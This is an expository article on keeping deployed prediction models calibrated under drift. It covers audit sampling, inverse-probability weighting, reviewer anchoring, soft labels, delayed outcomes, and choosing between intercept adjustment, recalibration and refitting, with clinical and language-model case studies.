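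A single forgetting factor cannot separate old examples that still help from those that do not. Google Research's *Learning the importance of training data under concept drift* notes that different kinds of information lose relevance at different rates, and proposes learning a separate importance for each training example. This could let a model keep the useful old examples and discount the rest, but it relies on later labels to tell them apart.

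If the old and new labels share the same mistake, no weighting of the two can remove it. A clinic that has always underdiagnosed a disease in one group of patients will have too few cases in every year of its data. A model trained on that data will learn that these patients are at low risk, and its probabilities will look well calibrated when checked against the clinic's own records. To find the error, someone has to check those patients with a better test.

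## Collecting human corrections that reveal the errors

Corrections reveal overconfidence only if the log also includes the model's original probability for each answer and the answers that reviewers confirmed. If the log keeps only the answers reviewers changed, every entry is an error, so the model's measured accuracy is zero at every level of confidence. The log should also record how likely reviewers were to check each case, because the cases they check are rarely a representative sample.

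### Choosing which answers to check

Most organisations can't check every answer, so they commonly send reviewers the ones with the lowest stated confidence. This finds many errors per hour of review, but it misses the confident errors, which contribute most to a model's overconfidence.

Suppose a model gives 800 answers with 95% confidence, of which 85% are right, and 200 with 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its average confidence is 88% and its accuracy is 80%, so the true gap is 8 points. Reviewers check all 200 of the less confident answers and a random 40 of the others. They find that 120 of the 200 and 34 of the 40 are correct, for a total of 154 out of 240. At the model's stated confidence, the expected total is 158. Pooling the 240 answers without weighting them therefore makes the model seem overconfident by less than 2 points.

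Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by giving more weight to cases that reviewers were unlikely to check. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, borrow the method from causal inference. The estimated average of any quantity m is

Σ (mᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ (1 / πᵢ),

where πᵢ is the chance that reviewers would check case i, and both sums run over the checked cases. To measure overconfidence, let m be the stated probability minus the result, coded 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each of the 40 confident answers had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so it counts 20 times. Their stated probabilities add up to 38 and 34 were right, an excess of 4, which the weights turn into 80. The other 200 answers have no excess. Dividing 80 by the total weight of 1,000 gives the true gap of 0.08.

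Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still noisy because reviewers checked only 40 of the confident answers. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 17 points. If reviewers had checked the two groups in proportion to their size, with 192 confident answers and 48 others, the same number of checks would have halved the standard error from 4.4 to 2.2 points.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in simulated audits. The researchers sorted GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test into bands by stated confidence and estimated the model's accuracy from 200 checked answers, repeating this 5,000 times. The typical error was 4.56 points when they checked the same number of answers from each band, and 2.46 points when they checked numbers proportional to each band's size. The model's stated confidence does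 not need to be calibrated for this method, because it is used only to group the answers.

It does need random selection within each group. In the example, reviewers found that 154 of the 1,000 answers were right, but they did not see 760 others. From these labels alone, accuracy could be anywhere from 15.4% to 91.4%. Only the random draw of the 40 answers justifies an estimate of 80%.

When selection depends only on stated confidence, the reliability diagram stays correct at each confidence level even without weights, though overall averages do not. Selection that depends on whether the answer was right distorts the individual levels too. Suppose a chatbot's log relies on user reports, and users are twice as likely to report a wrong answer as a right one. Answers that are right 80% of the time (4 to 1) would appear right only 67% of the time (2 to 1) in the log, so a calibrated model would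 look overconfident. Corbin and colleagues saw this kind of distortion in simulations with a perfectly calibrated model. Weights can correct it only if the difference in reporting rates is known, which it isn't when reports are voluntary.

Reviewing only a model's low-confidence outputs can miss many of its errors. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, analysed 541,621 reviews from a deployed accounting system in which bookkeepers confirmed or changed a model's categories for financial transactions. If reviewers had seen only the 20% of transactions with the lowest confidence, they would have missed 36.3% of the entries that bookkeepers corrected. A second model, trained on past reviews to predict whether a bookkeeper would confirm an entry, reduced this to 29.1%.

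A few missed cases can also cause a large error. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes using AI to mark job adverts as remote. About 95% of the marked adverts really were remote, but errors among the unmarked ones made the estimated link between remote work and pay nearly 40% too low. The paper's audit therefore has a person read every marked or ambiguous advert and a weighted random sample of the rest.

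### Active learning and random audits

Active learning chooses the cases whose labels should improve the model most, often those with the least certain predictions. These labels can be useful for training, but they are poor for estimating how often the model is wrong overall. If the rule always picks the most uncertain cases, the others have no chance of selection, so weighting the labels cannot make them represent all cases.

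*Active Testing* (2021) adapts the idea to measurement. It selects cases at random, giving those with a higher expected loss a greater chance of selection, then corrects for the unequal chances. Mutual information, a popular criterion in active learning, worked less well here than a simple measure of how spread out the predictions were. Choosing cases by the audited model's own uncertainty could also fail, because it tends to miss an overconfident model's confident errors. The paper therefore recommends selecting cases with a separate model, preferably an ensemble.

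The developers of a tool that sorts CVs stopped using uncertainty sampling after an audit. According to *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), the tool now suggests CVs for review from all four bands of its score, choosing from the middle two twice as often as from the top and bottom. Reviewers therefore see some of the tool's confident decisions, but the sample still isn't random because the order is fixed.

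Calibration can also drift during active learning without affecting the usual scores. *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026) tracked expected calibration error (ECE) over 24 rounds of labelling. Fully retraining the model in each round gave an average ECE of 5.1 points over the last five rounds, while two updating methods that needed less computation gave 8.0 and 10.2. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, did not differ. The ECE results varied widely between the six runs. Temperature scaling could correct the drift, but a developer who watched only F1 would not have known to apply it.

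A developer can divide the reviewers' time between a random sample for measuring calibration and a targeted sample for improving the model. The random sample must stay out of training, like any test set.

Some organisations mainly want to limit the number of errors that get through. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents a method that controls the error rate even if the confidence scores are miscalibrated. In its data-labelling tests, a simple version of the method saved reviewers more work when the scores were calibrated first, but the error guarantee held without calibration.

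### What reviewers see

In many systems, reviewers see the model's answer and either accept or change it. People who see an answer first tend to adopt it, a bias known as anchoring.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a language model's suggestions affect human labelling. They recruited 410 people to mark themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people per excerpt. One group worked without suggestions, and others saw labels the model proposed. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 when its output was compared with the first group's majority labels, and 0.79 when the same output was compared with the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, appeared 4 times in the labels made without suggestions and 19 times in those made with them.

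The suggestions also made people agree more often. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the share of those labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%. If reviewers all saw the same suggestion, high agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that they are right. But the task was subjective, so the experiment cannot show whether the labels became worse.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five studies in which a total of 3,132 people were asked six factual questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong. With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% correctly, and people with access to it answered 9.2% correctly. In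 the one study that measured confidence, the average confidence rating rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it.

In the last study, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as it does on a review screen. The share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% without AI to 1% with it, and the share they answered correctly fell from 27% to 7%. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one raised the share of correct answers to 14%, still about half the level without AI. These people were not trained reviewers, and a deployed model is right much more often than this one was. The size of the effect may therefore be very different in practice, but there is little reason to think reviewers are immune to it.

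Anchoring can completely hide overconfidence from an audit. Of the 800 answers the model gave with a stated confidence of 95%, 15% were wrong. If anchored reviewers accept two thirds of those errors, they record only 5% of the answers as wrong. Measured accuracy is then 95%, so the model appears perfectly calibrated.

The usual protection against anchoring is blind labelling, in which the reviewer gives an answer before seeing the model's answer or confidence. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a deployed version in which a language model and a human reviewer label each conversation independently. If they agree, the label stands. Otherwise, a second reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the model's reasoning. This protects the first reviewer from anchoring but not the second, who also never sees conversations where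 the model and the first reviewer made the same error.

Reviewers may also need to work without seeing the outcome. In the audit of job adverts, a reader who knew the salary might be more inclined to label a well-paid job as remote, which would bias the labels towards the link under study, between salary and remote work.

Blind labelling takes longer than accepting suggestions, so an organisation might use it only for the random audit sample. Warning reviewers that the AI can be wrong takes less time. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments set in a medical context that such warnings reduced people's adoption of an AI's biases. But a warning leaves the model's answer on the screen, so it is a weaker safeguard for labels meant to measure the model.

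Reviewers also differ in reliability. Sinha and Pandey looked at bookkeepers who rarely revised their own decisions, counting each bookkeeper-client pair separately. In 1,211 of these pairs, 99.2% of the corrections survived without being overturned by another reviewer. In another 577, only 5.2% did. Sinha and Pandey had divided the groups by survival, so some difference was inevitable, but the second group scored slightly higher on a measure based on speed and consistency. An organisation therefore can't identify reliable reviewers by how quickly and consistently they work, and has to give some of their cases to a second reviewer to check.

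### When labellers disagree

Even careful people working blind may label the same case differently. Developers often keep the majority label and discard the individual votes, which changes the standard they compare the model's probabilities with.

Suppose that for each of many sentences, 70% of people would choose label A. One model always gives A a probability of 70%, and a second always gives it 95%. The table shows how both models would perform in three audits.

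| Label used in the audit | How often it is A | Model stating 70% | Model stating 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random person | 70% | calibrated | 25 points overconfident |
| Majority of 3 people | 78% | 8 points underconfident | 17 points overconfident |
| Majority of 100 people | nearly 100% | 30 points underconfident | 5 points underconfident |

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) demonstrates the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Measured against the majority labels, a hypothetical classifier that outputs the exact share of votes for each label had an ECE of 25 points, worse than the 14 points of RoBERTa, a real language model. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE to 3 points, but the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares, on a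 scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

A temperature fitted to majority labels can leave a model too confident where people disagree. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, from July 2026, compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with those fitted to soft labels, which record the share of votes for each answer. It scored both against the vote shares on held-out items. The majority-label temperature gave the worse Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The difference was 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs, where people mostly agreed, and 0.045 to 0.134 for pairs of sentences, with an average of 0.079. The temperature fitted to soft labels was about 1.3 times as high for photographs and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for sentence pairs.

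The type of label probably explains only part of the large gap for language. The study fitted the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set, whereas ChaosNLI consists of sentences on which earlier labellers had been divided. On one part of ChaosNLI, a small model's ECE against the majority labels was still 24 points with the majority-label temperature, but only 4 with the temperature fitted to soft labels. If the two sets of sentences had been equally hard, the majority-label temperature should have done at least about as well on this measure. Some of the gap therefore seems to be the familiar problem of using a temperature fitted before the data shifted. The models were also small, and on that part of ChaosNLI they were right only about half the time.

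*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison, because its training and test sentences both came from ChaosNLI. A model trained on soft labels had a Brier score of 0.079 against the votes, compared with 0.113 for one trained on majority labels and then temperature-scaled. The order reversed against the majority labels, where the first model had an ECE of 9.8 points and the second 3.8. An auditor who kept only the majority labels would have rejected the model that better reflected people's uncertainty.

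Label smoothing can't replace the votes, because it adds the same doubt to every case. In Kohli's tests, the model's uncertainty correlated with people's disagreement at 0.64 with soft labels, and at 0.45 to 0.49 with smoothing at five strengths. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) also found that, for images of digits, soft labels improved calibration where people disagreed and mostly did little harm elsewhere.

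Soft labels require several people to judge each case. Kohli found that about ten people per case were enough for 87% to 95% of the improvement in matching the vote shares, but that the model needed 20 to 50 to learn which sentences were the most ambiguous. These numbers may differ for other tasks. If people's judgements are used only to measure the model's calibration and not to train it, one randomly chosen person per case is enough, provided there are many cases, as the first row of the table shows.

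Vote shares are the right standard only for predicting how people would judge a case. If six of ten pathologists call a tumour malignant, the share of such tumours that are malignant may not be 60%, because all ten pathologists may be missing the same sign.

### When the truth comes late or never

An expert's judgement can stand in for the truth when the expert has evidence that settles the question, as a bookkeeper with a receipt does. It is a much worse substitute when the outcome is still in the future. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 1,000 loan applicants a 20% chance of default. A loan officer asked for yes-or-no labels would reasonably mark every applicant "will repay", because repayment is more likely. Recalibrating the model on these labels would push its 20% estimates towards zero, making a calibrated model overconfident. Asking the officer for probabilities avoids this,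 but the model then learns any miscalibration in the officer's forecasts.

The officer's corrections are still useful while the bank waits for loan outcomes, for instance to catch an income that the model has misread. Once the bank knows some outcomes, it can also check how good the officer's judgement was.

An imperfect checker can even give a correct estimate of accuracy if the auditor knows its error rates. Say the checker accepts a share s of right answers and a share α of wrong ones. If it accepts a share q of all answers, the true accuracy is

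θ = (q − α) / (s − α).

The anchored reviewers accepted all of the right answers (s = 1), two thirds of the wrong ones (α = 0.667) and 95% of answers overall. The estimated share of right answers is therefore θ = (0.95 − 0.667) / (1 − 0.667) = 0.85, which matches the true share. But the estimate is sensitive to α, and would have been 0.80 if the auditor had put α at 0.75. The auditor can learn s and α only from cases where the truth is known, and those cases have to resemble the rest.

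The same formula applies when a second language model does the checking. Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels needed to measure the checker's error rates with the number needed when people check a random sample of the answers directly. The second model saved human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of models on their text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was usually right, so a checker could score well just by accepting most of its answers.

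Some outcomes are never observed because people acted on the model's prediction. Corbin and colleagues studied models that advise doctors not to order a blood test when the result is highly predictable. If doctors follow the advice, the hospital gets results only for the cases that are harder to predict. In simulations with Stanford patient records, the measured AUC then fell below the true value by up to 20%, enough that a hospital might withdraw a model that was working well.

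They propose withholding a small random share of the alerts, such as 5%. Doctors would order those tests as usual, and each result would count 20 times in the evaluation. This recovered the true AUC in the simulations. Because the hospital sets the share itself, it doesn't have to guess why some doctors ignore alerts. Withholding these alerts leads to a few unnecessary blood tests, but randomly withholding a warning about sepsis would be much harder to justify.

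Organisations often settle for a substitute outcome instead. In the accounting system, a correction counts as right unless another reviewer overturns it, even if nobody looks at it again. Sinha and Pandey's second model had an ECE of 3.7 points, but this measures how well it predicted whether a bookkeeper would confirm an entry. Any errors that bookkeepers confirmed counted as correct.

No deployment reported in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured calibration, rather than just accuracy, before and after feeding corrections back to the model. Sinha and Pandey report calibration at only one point. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a system that works out from medical records which treatments patients received, with people reviewing the cases in rounds. The study comes closer in one respect,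 because it measured calibration after each round on patients nobody had yet reviewed. The system's confidence score had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.8 points, compared with 27.8 for the language model's stated confidence.

Better calibration made it easier to tell when people could stop reviewing. With the study's score, the estimated share of remaining errors fell to 5% after people had reviewed 56% of the patients, though the true share had already reached 5% at 42%. With the model's own stated confidence, the estimate did not fall below 5% until they had reviewed 84%. This comparison is between two measures of confidence, so it does not show whether corrections improved either one. A team deploying the model could test that by running the old and updated versions on the same new random sample, with blind labels that neither version had trained on.

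## How much of the model to re-estimate

Suppose a frozen model has drifted and its developer has a random sample of recent cases with known outcomes. The developer can use the sample to correct anywhere from one number in the model to all of them. Correcting too few leaves part of the error in place, but if the developer corrects too many, estimates from a small recent sample replace what the model learned from its original data.

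### The ladder of updates

A logistic model with q features gives a case the log-odds z. Developers usually choose among five options for how much of the model to re-estimate, each more flexible than the one before.

| Update | New log-odds | Parameters estimated | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | z | 0 | Nothing, but it adds no error |
| Adjust the intercept | a + z | 1 | A change that moves every case's log-odds equally, such as a base-rate shift |
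| Adjust intercept and slope | a + b·z | 2 | The same, plus predictions that are too extreme or too moderate |
| Refit | New weights for all q features | q + 1 | Concept drift in features the model already uses |
| Add m predictors | New weights for q + m features | q + m + 1 | Concept drift that depends on something the model ignored |

*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of 70 papers, uses "recalibration" for changing the intercept and slope, "revision" for estimating new weights, and "extension" for adding predictors. Recalibration needs only the old predictions and the new outcomes, so hospitals can pool the data without sharing whole patient records. It also leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, as long as the slope is positive.

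The counts in the table are for two outcomes. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2017) gives formulas for any number of outcomes. With k outcomes and q features, adjusting intercepts and slopes requires estimating k(k − 1) parameters, and refitting requires (q + 1)(k − 1). For three outcomes and three features, that is six against eight, so recalibration saves only two parameters. If there are fewer features than outcomes, it saves none.

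Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity*, show what each update does to a real model. Eurolung1 is a European model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. Huang and colleagues applied it to 1,085 patients in Beijing, 91 of whom had complications, and then updated it in three ways. These are four of its nine parameters:

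| | Original | Intercept adjusted | Intercept and slope adjusted | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| Age, per year | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Open-chest surgery (25 patients) | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| Chronic kidney disease (5 patients) | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |

Adjusting the intercept roughly halved every patient's odds of a complication. Adjusting the slope as well multiplied every weight by 1.34, because the original predictions were too moderate. Refitting reversed the effect of open-chest surgery, which multiplied the odds of a complication by 1.6 in the original model and by 0.4 in the refitted one. It also raised the factor for kidney disease from 1.2 to 4.7, based on five patients. These changes are more likely to be due to chance than to a real difference in the effects in Beijing.

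All three updated models passed the calibration test that the original had failed. Refitting raised the AUC only from 0.694 to 0.703, and even that small gain may be an overestimate, because Huang and colleagues measured it on the same patients they had used for the refit.

### Why flexible updates need more data

Every parameter estimated from the new sample adds some chance error. For a model of the right form with d parameters fitted to n labels, this error increases log loss on new cases by about d/(2n), a standard large-sample approximation. With 456 labels, the increase is about 0.001 for one parameter and 0.016 for 15. Refitting is worthwhile only if errors in the old weights increase log loss by more than this. In small samples, the increase from refitting is larger than the formula suggests.

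Even a single parameter can cost more than it gains. The standard error of an adjusted intercept is about

1 / √( Σ p(1 − p) ),

where the sum runs over the newly labelled cases. For 456 patients with a 13% risk each, this is 0.14 in log-odds, or about 1.6 percentage points of risk. Leaving the model alone keeps the true shift as an error, whereas adjusting the intercept replaces it with a random error of about this size. On average, then, adjusting helps only if the true shift is larger than the standard error.

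Calibration curves with no fixed formula, such as those from isotonic regression, need even more data. Li and Yang (2026), in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, analyse a model that answers many related questions, each with its own n labels. They measure how much estimation error raises the Brier score above that of perfect recalibration. This increase shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a constant offset, but only in proportion to n^(−2/3) for a curve that can take any rising shape. For the curve, eight times as many labels reduce the increase only to a quarter.

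Pooling the labels helps when the questions have similar curves. In Li and Yang's example of 300 questions with 16 labels each, estimating a separate curve for every question gives an error on the order of 0.16. Estimating one shared shape from all 4,800 labels gives an error of about 0.0035, and giving each question its own offset adds at most about 0.06. These figures ignore constant factors, so they are mainly useful relative to each other. A company with many small sites could similarly estimate one shared curve and an offset for each site.

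An earlier experiment with language models fits this theory. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) mixed exam questions from 57 subjects in different proportions. For each mixture, they looked for a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of PaLM 2's answers would be right. Using 20 labelled questions from the mixture, they found a valid threshold for 47% of mixtures. Using a single curve for all subjects together, they found one for 64%. A second model, trained on thousands of other labelled mixtures, did best, at 85%, although it was given only 20 unlabelled questions from each new mixture.

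### Closed testing

A developer can use the new data to choose between leaving the model alone, adjusting the intercept, adjusting the intercept and slope, and refitting. The closed testing procedure does this with up to three likelihood-ratio tests, each of which compares refitting with a simpler option to see whether refitting explains the new outcomes significantly better. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, and the developer compares it with a chi-squared distribution.

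Van Calster and colleagues set out the steps, which for two outcomes are:

1. Choose a significance level, such as 5%.
2. Compare the original model with the refitted one, using q + 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, keep the original and stop.
3. Compare the intercept adjustment with the refitted model, using q degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adjust the intercept and stop.
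4. Compare the intercept-and-slope adjustment with the refitted model, using q − 1 degrees of freedom. If the difference is not significant, adjust both. Otherwise, refit.

With 14 features and a 5% significance level, the statistic must exceed 25.0 in the first comparison, 23.7 in the second and 22.4 in the third. Suppose it is 40 for the original model and 16 for the model with the adjusted intercept. The original fits significantly worse than the refitted model, but the model with the adjusted intercept does not, so the developer adjusts the intercept.

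The procedure changes nothing unless the first comparison is significant, so it alters a model that needed no change only about 5% of the time. But it can miss simple shifts. Suppose only the intercept has moved, and correcting it would add 6 to the statistic. A test of the intercept alone would detect this, since its threshold is 3.8. In the first step of closed testing, the other 14 parameters add about 14 by chance. The total of around 20 is below the threshold of 25.0, so the developer leaves the model as it is.

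A significant test result also doesn't guarantee that the refitted model will predict better. Van Calster and colleagues applied closed testing to a model that estimates the probabilities that a pregnancy doctors cannot locate on ultrasound is failed, normal or ectopic. Recalibration alone greatly improved the model's performance, but closed testing selected refitting. This was reasonable because the original model was based on only 197 women, 12 of them with ectopic pregnancies, while one of the new samples had 1,422 women and 128 ectopic pregnancies. Pulling the refitted weights towards the recalibrated ones improved calibration further. Van Calster and colleagues recommend full refitting only when the sample is large for every outcome.

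Closed testing does not consider adding predictors, so the developer has to decide about those separately.

### Lung transplants: refitting on one quarter at a time

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) used US lung transplant records to test the whole range of updates except adding predictors. Their starting model predicted death within a year of the operation and was built from 2,853 patients who had transplants between 2007 and 2009, of whom 508 (17.8%) died. After each of the 24 quarters from 2010 to 2015, they updated the model on that quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's. The quarters averaged 456 patients and 60 deaths each, and mortality from 2010 to 2015 was 13.2%.

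They repeated the experiment with a longer window, in which each update used the latest quarter and the seven before it.

| Strategy | Parameters | Brier, 1 quarter | AUC, 1 quarter | Slope, 1 quarter | Brier, 8 quarters | AUC, 8 quarters | Slope, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 |
| Adjust intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 | 0.113 | 0.608 | 0.803 |
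| Adjust intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.113 | 0.607 | 0.917 |
| Closed testing | varies | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.600 | 0.635 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.761 |

The small differences in Brier score matter here because giving every patient the average risk of 13.2% would have scored 0.115. The frozen model did worse than that, and the recalibrated model did slightly better. Mortality fell by about 0.35 in log-odds, well above the standard error of 0.14 for an intercept estimated from one quarter's data, so adjusting the intercept was justified.

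Refitting on one quarter's data produced very poorly calibrated models. On the fitted calibration line, which has a slope of 0.021 and a reported intercept of −1.835, a predicted risk of 5% corresponds to a death rate of 13%, and a predicted risk of 50% to a death rate of 14%. The refitted models could still rank patients slightly better than chance (AUC 0.570), so a few extreme predictions probably flattened the slope. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had the large rise in creatinine that one of the weights describes, so their data contained no information about that weight.

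Refitting on a short recent window recreates the problem of narrow training data. The starting model had 34 deaths per parameter, and each refit had only four. The newer patients were more relevant, but far too few to estimate 15 parameters.

With the seven older quarters added, each refit used data on about 480 deaths, and the slope rose to 0.761. That was still no better than the frozen model's 0.791, and the Brier score only matched that of a one-parameter adjustment fitted to a single quarter of data. Refitting every two years, on eight new quarters, gave a slope of only 0.570, perhaps because each model stayed in use for two years.

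Closed testing, which was meant to prevent the bad refits, prevented only some of them. With one quarter of data per update, it left the model alone 12 times, adjusted the intercept three times, adjusted both the intercept and slope four times, and refitted the model five times. With two quarters, it never refitted, and the calibration slope was 0.766. With four quarters, it refitted five times, and the calibration slope dropped to 0.572 even though each update used more data. The chi-squared thresholds assume large samples, and with so few deaths per parameter the tests probably led to too many refits.

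This model ranked patients poorly to begin with, and most of its error came from a general fall in mortality. Schnellinger and colleagues warn that adjusting the intercept may not be the best method when the features and the event rate change together.

### Youth surveys: how many labels each update needs

In the quarterly cohorts, the amount of new data depended on what the transplant centres produced. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) deliberately varied the amount in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They used five rounds of a US school survey, from 2015 to 2023, in which 68,682 students answered a question about suicide attempts in the past year and 6,855 reported at least one. Their score predicts this answer from 14 others, on subjects such as bullying, sleep and alcohol, but leaves out direct questions about suicide. They fitted the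 score to the 2015 survey and froze it.

The score kept ranking students well, with an AUC between 0.852 and 0.860 in the four later surveys. Its calibration slope stayed within 0.013 of 1. But it overestimated the average risk in 2017, 2019 and 2023, with intercepts of −0.27, −0.12 and −0.15. In 2017 there were 82.5% as many attempts as it predicted. In 2021 the intercept was 0.03, close to the ideal of 0.

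A correction based on the known base rate would have made the 2023 predictions worse. Attempts were more common in 2023 than in 2015, so this correction would have added about 0.11 to the intercept, but the correct offset was −0.15. Students in 2023 gave more of the answers associated with attempts, so the frozen score's predictions rose. But students with the same answers were less likely to report an attempt than in 2015, so part of the shift was concept drift. An intercept adjustment could correct this drift because it affected all levels of risk about equally.

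For each later survey, Ma and colleagues drew between 250 and 4,000 labelled students, updated the score in three ways and tested it on students from other sampling units. They repeated this 50 times. They counted an update as successful if the calibration intercept was within 0.10 of zero and the slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. The table shows how often updates with 1,000 labels succeeded.

| Survey | Attempts among the 1,000 (median) | Adjust intercept | Adjust intercept and slope | Refit |
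|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 79 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 101 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 114 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 103 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

With 2,000 labels, adjusting the intercept succeeded in 92% to 100% of repetitions, and with 4,000 in 98% to 100%.

With 250 labels, of which 19 to 27 were attempts, refitting lowered the median AUC by 0.036 to 0.043 and raised the Brier score by about 0.005. Intercept adjustment beat refitting on both measures in all 50 repetitions for every survey. Even with 1,000 labels, the refitted score ranked students slightly worse than the frozen one. If a school can follow up only the 10% of students with the highest scores, adjusting the intercept doesn't change which students it follows up, but refitting on few labels replaces some of them largely by chance.

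A single update would probably succeed less often than these rates suggest. In every repetition, Ma and colleagues made five updates on different samples and measured the calibration of the combined predictions, so the random errors of the five partly cancelled. The students also had unequal survey weights, so 1,000 labels gave only as much precision as about 400 to 600 equally weighted ones. By the usual formula, an intercept estimated from one such sample would have a standard error of roughly 0.15 to 0.2, enough to miss the 0.10 limit at least half the time. A team that can make only one update would need to plan for several thousand labels to get that precision.

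Updating on small samples mainly added noise in 2021, when the score was already calibrated. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a similar result for a classifier that judges whether a video has shown enough to answer a question. Correcting the classifier with labels helped only where the base rate had shifted, and otherwise slightly reduced its accuracy.

A model fitted to the most recent earlier survey was no more reliable than the 2015 one, and met the calibration rule in only one of three tests. Penalising large weights more strongly, which pulled them towards zero, also did not fix the refits on 250 labels. Ma and colleagues did not test pulling the weights towards their 2015 values, or the Bayesian dynamic updating described earlier. Either would have kept more of the old information.

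The survey also moved from spring to autumn in 2021 and from paper to tablets in 2023, and its response rate fell from 60% in 2015 to 35% in 2023. Some of the drift may therefore come from changes in how students answered or who took part. The score also identifies attempts that students have already reported, so its success rates may not apply to predictions of future events.

### Few labels for language models and text classifiers

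Language models usually have too many weights to refit on a few hundred cases, but their output probabilities can still be recalibrated with an intercept and a slope. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested an open model of about nine billion parameters that reads a patient's record and outputs a probability directly. For deaths in hospital, its AUC was high (0.926), but its average predicted risk was 31.2% although only 2.6% of patients died. Fitting an intercept and slope to 50 labelled patients cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 28.6 points to about 3. With 200 labels, the ECE on five such yes-or-no tasks was between 1.4 and 6.4 points.

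The ECE of 3 points with 50 labels does not show that the probabilities are useful, because giving every patient a risk of zero would produce an ECE of 2.6 points. A sample of 50 patients would contain about one death on average, and many samples would contain none. For rare outcomes, the developer should count events rather than labels and compare the model's Brier score with the score from predicting the base rate for every patient.

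Most of the improvement from recalibration tends to come from the first parameter, the intercept. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained text classifiers on three collections labelled for the same five emotions and tested each classifier on the other two collections. On average, the Brier score was 0.112 higher than that of a classifier trained on the test collection. An offset based only on the base rates in the training data cut this gap to 0.055, and an intercept fitted to labelled cases cut it to 0.031. Adding a slope reduced it to 0.029, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.023.

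The remaining loss was mostly in discrimination. The transferred classifiers had lost 55% of the native classifiers' ability to separate cases, and 82% for surprise. The labellers of the different collections seem to have meant different things by "surprise", and adjusting the probabilities can't fix that.

About 50 labels were enough to recalibrate classifiers for a collection of film subtitles. Recalibrating for rare emotions in a collection of Reddit comments took more, because small samples often contained no examples of them. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, a 2026 study of text classification in African languages, recommends 100 to 200 labels per language. The study tuned a system to reach a reliability target of 90% in each language. With 20 labels, the system reached the target on average, but the standard deviation between samples was 6 points, compared with 2 points with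 200 labels.

The source of the labels also matters. In that study, reliability for Moroccan Arabic fell to 80% when the labels came from a dataset's official development set instead of a random split. Lee and colleagues fitted a temperature to medical exam questions and applied it to diagnostic cases, where it raised the ECE from 7.1 to 11.2 points.

When a model's answers themselves are wrong, recalibration needs few labels but helps only to a limited extent. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) compared ways of improving on Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities for a given list of options, in 13 text-classification tests. Calibrating Jev's outputs on 400 labels closed 23% of the performance gap between Jev and the published methods, and labels beyond the first 100 or so added little. LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen language model,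 closed 97% of the gap with 500 training labels and a separate validation set.

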